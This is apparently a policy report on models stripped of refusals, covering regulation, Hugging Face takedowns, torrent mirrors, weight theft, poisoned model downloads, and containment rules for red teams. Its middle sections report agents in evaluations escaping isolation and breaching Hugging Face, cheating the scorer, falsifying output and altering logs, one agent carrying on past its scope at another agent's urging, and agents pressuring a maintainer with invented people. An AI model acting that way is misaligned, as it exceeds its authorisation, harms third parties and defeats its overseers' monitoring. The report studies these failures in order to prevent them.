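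Stripping a model falls far below both limits. The journalist Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's restrictions at about $1,200. Suppose all that money went on renting chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

- 600 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations
- a third of 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Stripping would then use roughly 1/4,000 of the higher limit and 1/40 of the lower one. The chip price and speed are rough assumptions, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 40 for stripping to reach even the lower limit. Abliteration edits the weights without retraining and should need even less compute.

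The test measures how much work a modifier did, which is sensible if the aim is to find companies that have in effect built a new model, but it is a poor way to find dangerous changes because removing refusals takes little work. A hobbyist who posts a stripped model for free may also fall outside the duties because they apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity.

The Act has more influence over the original developer. Under a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, they should build safeguards that withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training, and should consider how they release the model. A company that publishes weights therefore can't sensibly treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. But if the Commission orders a recall after publication, the company can do little beyond taking down its own download page.

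### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face can act without a court or a new law, because it decides what to host. Its content policy, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces in part, prohibits "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or suspend the uploader's account. Users can complain to the company or take a dispute to an outside body.

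Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean someone *designed* it for attacks. The clause on malicious code is also unclear, because a model doesn't attempt to generate malware until someone asks it to, and an unmodified model may write some too.

Another, potentially stricter clause requires people to take appropriate steps before uploading a model to minimise the risk that anyone could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material", according to ConductAtlas. The clause appears to be aimed at Australian users. Someone who has removed all of a model's refusals would find it hard to show that they had minimised that risk. If Hugging Face applied the clause to everyone, it could probably remove most stripped models without deciding whether anyone had built them for hacking.

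In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other stripped models were still up in November, including an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other people's models that were openly advertised for offensive hacking also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had treated the models differently.

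The simplest explanation is that the removed model's name revealed its purpose, or that somebody complained about that model and not the others. If the name was the reason, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a less revealing one without changing the weights. The policy would then affect how people market stripped models much more than what the models can do. It could also lead to the removal of an honest red teamer's accurately labeled model while missing one that a criminal labels a writing assistant.

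Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly in other areas too. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found models on the site for making sexual images of celebrities, which the policy forbids. In *Hugging Face*, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, relays the company's statement that it removes models that break its policies, but notes reports that users have uploaded harmful ones. The company receives too many uploads to examine every model closely, but it could search for terms such as "abliterated", as researchers have. The number of uploads therefore doesn't explain why it leaves openly labelled models in place.

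GitHub, which hosts the Heretic program, may restrict dual-use security material when attackers are using its platform to deliver an exploit or malware to victims. It usually does this by putting the material behind a login, keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and allows the owner to appeal. This policy protects researchers well because GitHub responds to a current attack and doesn't have to judge whether a tool is legitimate. It would do almost nothing to stop the misuse of stripped models, because a criminal can download one once and then run it elsewhere.

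### Copies that survive a takedown

Some people are sharing models over BitTorrent in case Hugging Face removes more. BitTorrent users download a file from one another's computers, so no single company has to host it. The file remains available as long as someone with a complete copy keeps sharing it.

Pirate Face offers to turn models from Hugging Face into torrents "that can never be taken down". It lists more than 669,000 eligible models, though not necessarily ones that anyone has saved, and publishes checksums that let users confirm a copy matches the original. The popular models listed on its front page had between one and nine people sharing them, while an illustration below them shows 1,240 people sharing a model after its removal from Hugging Face. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 765 gigabytes, had one sharer, so its torrent would stop working if that person switched off their computer and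 Hugging Face removed the original. The site also accepts new submissions only if the model is still on Hugging Face, so it can't yet rescue one that has been removed.

A smaller project focuses on stripped models. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, examined a members-only service that gives people credit for keeping files available. Members earn four times the normal rate for sharing the only remaining copy of a model. On 30 November its catalogue listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated. All the original pages were still public on Hugging Face the next day, so the project was saving models before any ban rather than restoring banned ones. The largest model was 84.5 gigabytes, about a ninth the size of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

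Closing LibreAGI might not achieve much because, as Park explains, its public catalogue contains the information needed to recreate each torrent under another service. The website doesn't identify its operators. Copyright wouldn't help the authorities much either, because LibreAGI accepts only models whose licences generally allow people to share copies.

People have already moved models this way after a ban. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitated real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users organised on the chat service Discord, saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. Civitai had given uploaders a short notice period, and this also gave those users time to save the models. A platform removing stripped models would do better to give little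 warning, but uploaders would then have less chance to object to a mistake.

A takedown still makes a stripped model harder to get, even when mirrors exist. Anyone who wants the model has to find a copy, trust its source and download a very large file, perhaps from one person's home connection. That may deter a curious teenager, but a determined criminal will probably manage it, as will a red team with legal approval.

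### Sellers, hosts, platforms and individuals

Governments can most easily reach companies that sell hosted access, because these companies are easy to find and can change the service or shut it down. No American law clearly forbids them from hosting a stripped model, so the problem is a lack of rules more than a lack of ways to enforce them. Civitai's retreat shows that a payment company can force a change without legislation, though it doesn't have to explain its decision publicly or consider whether it also cuts off honest testers.

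Large platforms are easy to find. MacCarthy argues that most people would have to get a dangerous model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) likewise thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real problem and hopes that cooperation with China will help. He also thinks a ban would push models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies. Those companies include security firms, so a ban without an exemption would deter many legitimate users, while some criminals would still be willing to look elsewhere.

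The law can reach individual publishers if the police can identify them. A few accounts supply most of the downloads, but most of their owners probably haven't committed an offence under current law, and some may live in countries that won't cooperate. If the popular accounts disappeared, others could post the same models under new names.

The hardest person to reach is someone who strips a model's safeguards at home and tells nobody. Platforms can't see the copy, there is no company to receive an export order, and the European duties were written for suppliers. If that person uses the model to attack a hospital, ordinary hacking law still covers the attack.

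## Whether those who keep stripped models can contain them

Supporters of vetted access and supporters of legal limits would both let approved holders, such as developers, security firms and government testers, keep models that rarely or never refuse requests. Both groups assume that these holders can keep control of the models. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of models whose safeguards it had deliberately relaxed, even though it has far more money and staff than any ordinary red team.

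### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each of the benchmark's 898 problems, a model gets a known flaw and has to write a working exploit for it. For the test, the company made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it also intentionally left off the safeguards it uses in its public products.

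The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. METR attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it names. Neither was a stripped model in the usual sense, because OpenAI was testing its own work. But a security firm that runs a stripped model as an agent has the same problem of preventing a model that readily carries out attacks from going beyond its assigned target.

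OpenAI had authorised attacks on practice targets inside an isolated test environment. It had not authorised the agents to use the internet, exchange messages between separate tasks or access another company's systems. According to KQED, the agents left the environment without being told to. They broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that they gained the ability to change the company's private source code, although Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model.

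OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's first incident didn't learn what this meant |
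| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail | The security team repaired the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | It shut them out, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing its source |
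| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The victim stopped the attack about six days before the holder realized that anything serious was wrong. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI instead credits its own alert with the discovery.

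OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate what the monitors could have done at the time, because OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this behaviour.

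### How much the missing safeguards mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and supporting software. A red team that runs a stripped model has to supply its own prompt and software.

Relaxed safeguards were one cause, but training had also rewarded the prototype for some kinds of cheating, and the test gave it little reason to stop. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. A security firm could create similar pressure by telling an agent to break into a well-protected server and giving it no way to report failure.

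Some agents left the message board after describing the attack as unethical. Another noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then continued when a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A fully stripped model would plausibly produce fewer agents that leave, but refusing a user's request and staying within an assignment are different behaviours, and these results don't show how much removing the first would damage the second.

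OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting the prototype, cutting off researchers' access to it, and delaying major training runs. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during trial-and-error training or an evaluation. It also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June might have had to pause it if the alert had counted as severe enough.

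### METR's findings

Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days between them at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that the agents had developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They spent much of the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read that the scorer might reject an answer obtained the wrong way. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI said the effort was pointless because its version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

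METR found that more than 7% of the transcripts it studied contained output that an agent had deliberately falsified. The examples METR saw were all tests that a reader would easily notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Agents also altered some activity logs, although METR didn't see them change the source of the transcripts. A holder who plans to rely on logs therefore needs to keep at least one record that the model can't write to.

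METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the two had agreed to leave the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes out of the investigation. The findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but they don't show whether the fixes will work.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

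The state relies on two general laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A $2,500 penalty is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations, so the orders would probably matter more.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's response that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He also described "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. He has a point about the other laboratories, but a danger being common doesn't excuse a holder who was warned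 about it and kept going. The laboratories' shared recognition of the danger also makes the attack look more foreseeable.

Neither law depends on whether a model is closed, open-weight or stripped. If California's argument succeeds, a security firm that promises its clients strict isolation and doesn't provide it might face a similar claim. The firm would have trouble blaming the model because it chose to remove or relax the safeguards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* makes a similar point in moral terms: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next."

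### Two tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

A test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 1 December seems to have gone much better. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

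The exercise can be called contained because all the reported attacks hit the simulation. But AISI designed it to measure ability. The abstract includes no account of how the institute confined the models, so the result is weak evidence for any particular containment method.

Between 25 and 28 July, while OpenAI was still investigating its own incident, AISI failed to contain agents in one of its evaluations, and they targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

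These agents did not escape, since AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It hadn't told the agents to leave third parties alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without going beyond its limits.

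Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A holder therefore can't assume that a setup that was safe with an earlier model will be safe with the next one.

These figures also show how little a few clean runs prove. Suppose every run has the overall July rate of misbehaviour, 10 in 122, and the runs are independent. The chance that 12 runs in a row stay within bounds is:

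(112 ÷ 122)¹² ≈ 36%

Even if all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs stayed inside the simulation, a setup that let agents out as often as July's did would produce the same result about a third of the time. This estimate is rough because some of the July agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, whereas OpenAI missed warnings for weeks. But AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself, so AISI learned of the problem from its general security monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American. He said the summer's incidents had this failure in common, although OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI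 had done so on purpose.

These cases don't show how often ordinary red teams fail to contain their models. They involved some of the most capable models in the world, often running many copies at once, and a security firm with a stripped 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to repeat them. A firm that gives a stripped GLM-5.3 control of a fast machine with an internet connection comes closer to those conditions. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

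### Stolen weights and borrowed accounts

Control can also fail when a model behaves as its holder intends but someone else obtains a copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted them as a torrent. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer, even though the copy was watermarked.

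*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed work on preventing the theft of model weights. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. The study recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

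A small security firm will never reach the highest level of weight security, but it may not need to. If its stripped model came from public weights, a thief gains little more than the time it would take to strip another copy. Theft matters much more for a developer's helpful-only models and permissive variants, because their weights aren't available anywhere else. Strict weight security is therefore most important at companies like OpenAI. Requiring it of everyone who holds a stripped 8-billion-parameter model would cost a lot and add almost no protection.

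Accounts are easier to steal than weights. A thief needs only a password or an access key, and then looks to the host like an approved customer doing approved work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used logins that people had left exposed on the internet. A tester could expose a permissive variant in the same way by leaving its access key in a public code file.

OpenAI's sign-in rules guard against stolen passwords but do less to stop a customer who passes the identity checks and then sells access. Some of the illegal resellers in the NCSC's November warning might operate this way. The host could look for one account with as much activity as fifty users, or for requests that don't match the customer's stated business. A firm with its own server has to watch for this itself, and SentinelOne and Censys found hundreds of exposed servers running models without guardrails, which suggests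 that many owners don't. Account theft is also a problem only where somebody vets the users, since nobody needs to steal access to a service that sells it to almost anyone.

### Downloads that attack the tester

A red team can also bring in malware with the model it downloads. In late November, the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five of them, downloaded 2,428 times in total, carried hidden attacks on their users. The five came from two accounts, and all were advertised in their names as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The three from one account also had "cyber" in their names, so security testers were an obvious audience.

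Two of the models contained a remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder control a Windows computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the trojan could steal saved passwords, record typing and take pictures through the webcam. Antivirus products did not flag either of the two files containing it. The other three models carried hidden instructions for AI coding agents to fetch and run a program from the internet.

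The title's "2400+ victims" is almost certainly too high, because loading the models did nothing by itself. The trojan ran only if the user copied a command that the model printed, and the other attack needed an agent with permission to run commands. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but the attacker did not add the instructions that made them print the command until 26 November, the day before the count. Anyone who downloaded them earlier got the trojan without those instructions.

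Such models are also rare. ThreatDown had counted 15,865 uploads with names like these in July, so five would be about one in 3,000, though the scan may have missed other kinds of tampering. Attackers also spread malware under other names. The Hacker News (2026) listed six related repositories that spread a password stealer in a separate campaign in May, and only one had "uncensored" in its name.

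Even a small risk matters to a red team because its computers hold material that would help an attacker. The hospital's tester may keep a list of the hospital's unpatched flaws, a working exploit and several passwords on the same laptop as the model. If she installs a trojan there, an intruder gains a better route into the hospital than the flaws she was hired to find. She is also more likely than most users to let a model execute commands as an agent.

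Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German report, found one of the malicious files still available through Ollama, with 173 downloads. The file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, matched that of the file malspark had analysed. Matching checksums prove that two copies are identical, so a tester who compared them would have confirmed that her copy was faithful without learning that it was poisoned.

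Red teams are safer downloading the stock model from its developer and stripping it in house than using a stripped copy from a stranger. This is a practical argument for letting them make stripped models even where the law restricts publishing them. If making them were banned while public copies stayed in circulation, the ban would push testers towards those copies.

### Rules for keeping a stripped model

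In a 2008 guide to security testing, the US standards agency NIST tells testers to agree on written rules of engagement with the system's owner and to plan how to store and destroy the data they collect. Extending these practices to the model itself, and adding the lessons of 2026, suggests seven rules.

| Rule | Who has proposed or adopted something like it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
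| Written scope, repeated in the model's instructions | NIST, for human testers; AISI now says evaluators should limit the scope of misbehaviour in advance | AISI's agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone |
| Isolation | OpenAI and AISI have both tightened network controls | Agents reached real organisations in both July incidents |
| Live monitoring, with logs the model can't alter | OpenAI and AISI | Both learned of the attacks late |
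| Provenance checks | Düzgün offers a free scanner for model files | Poisoned downloads |
| A named custodian who can stop the work | OpenAI now specifies who can stop a run; RAND recommends limiting who can reach weights | Early warnings didn't reach the right people |
| A deletion date | NIST, for test data; OpenAI locked its prototype away, but only after the attack | Theft from forgotten copies |
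| Incident reporting | AISI published its failure; METR wants independent investigations | Other holders can't learn from incidents they never hear about |

A written scope is the easiest rule to adopt, and some evidence supports it, since GPT-6 Cyber committed no violations in OpenAI's tests once the company added safety instructions. But OpenAI had trained that model to stay in scope, and a stripped model may be less obedient. The agent that paused at Hugging Face and then carried on is another reason not to rely on instructions alone.

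How much isolation is possible depends on the job. The bank's attacking model only has to write hostile prompts, so it can run on a machine with no internet connection and no ability to execute commands, while separate software passes the prompts to the chatbot. The hospital tester's model must reach the hospital's server, so she can't fully isolate it, but she can put a firewall between them that blocks every other address, including the clinic next door. ThreatRoundup recommends running local agents on a disposable virtual machine with no real accounts, which would also limit the damage from a poisoned download.

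The monitoring rule is the hardest for small teams to follow. OpenAI can page an engineer at night, but a firm with two employees can't watch an agent around the clock. It can instead run the agent only while someone is at the desk, and set it to stop after a fixed time or number of failed attempts. That would slow the work, but AISI's experience suggests that a lot can go wrong in three unattended days. In a firm that small, the custodian may also be the person running the test. The hospital could then give someone on its own staff the power to cut the connection.

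Deletion dates have the least support. Neither OpenAI's August account nor AISI's incident report proposes one. If the original weights are public, a tester can delete her stripped copy after each job and easily make another when she needs it, so a deletion date may do little to benefit anyone else. It would be more useful for weights that a developer has lent to an outside tester. Researchers who must repeat an experiment with exactly the same file need an exception, or at least a date for deciding whether to keep it.

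Incident reporting has a different weakness, because holders have good reasons to stay quiet. A security firm that admits its agent attacked the wrong hospital may lose its clients and be sued. Under METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, investigators rather than the holder would establish which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address it. They could publish basic facts early, because a full investigation might take months.

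The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain serious events, but it may leave out the incidents most relevant here. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example, but OpenAI's agents broke in during a structured test, so the company could argue that the bill wouldn't require it to report such an attack.
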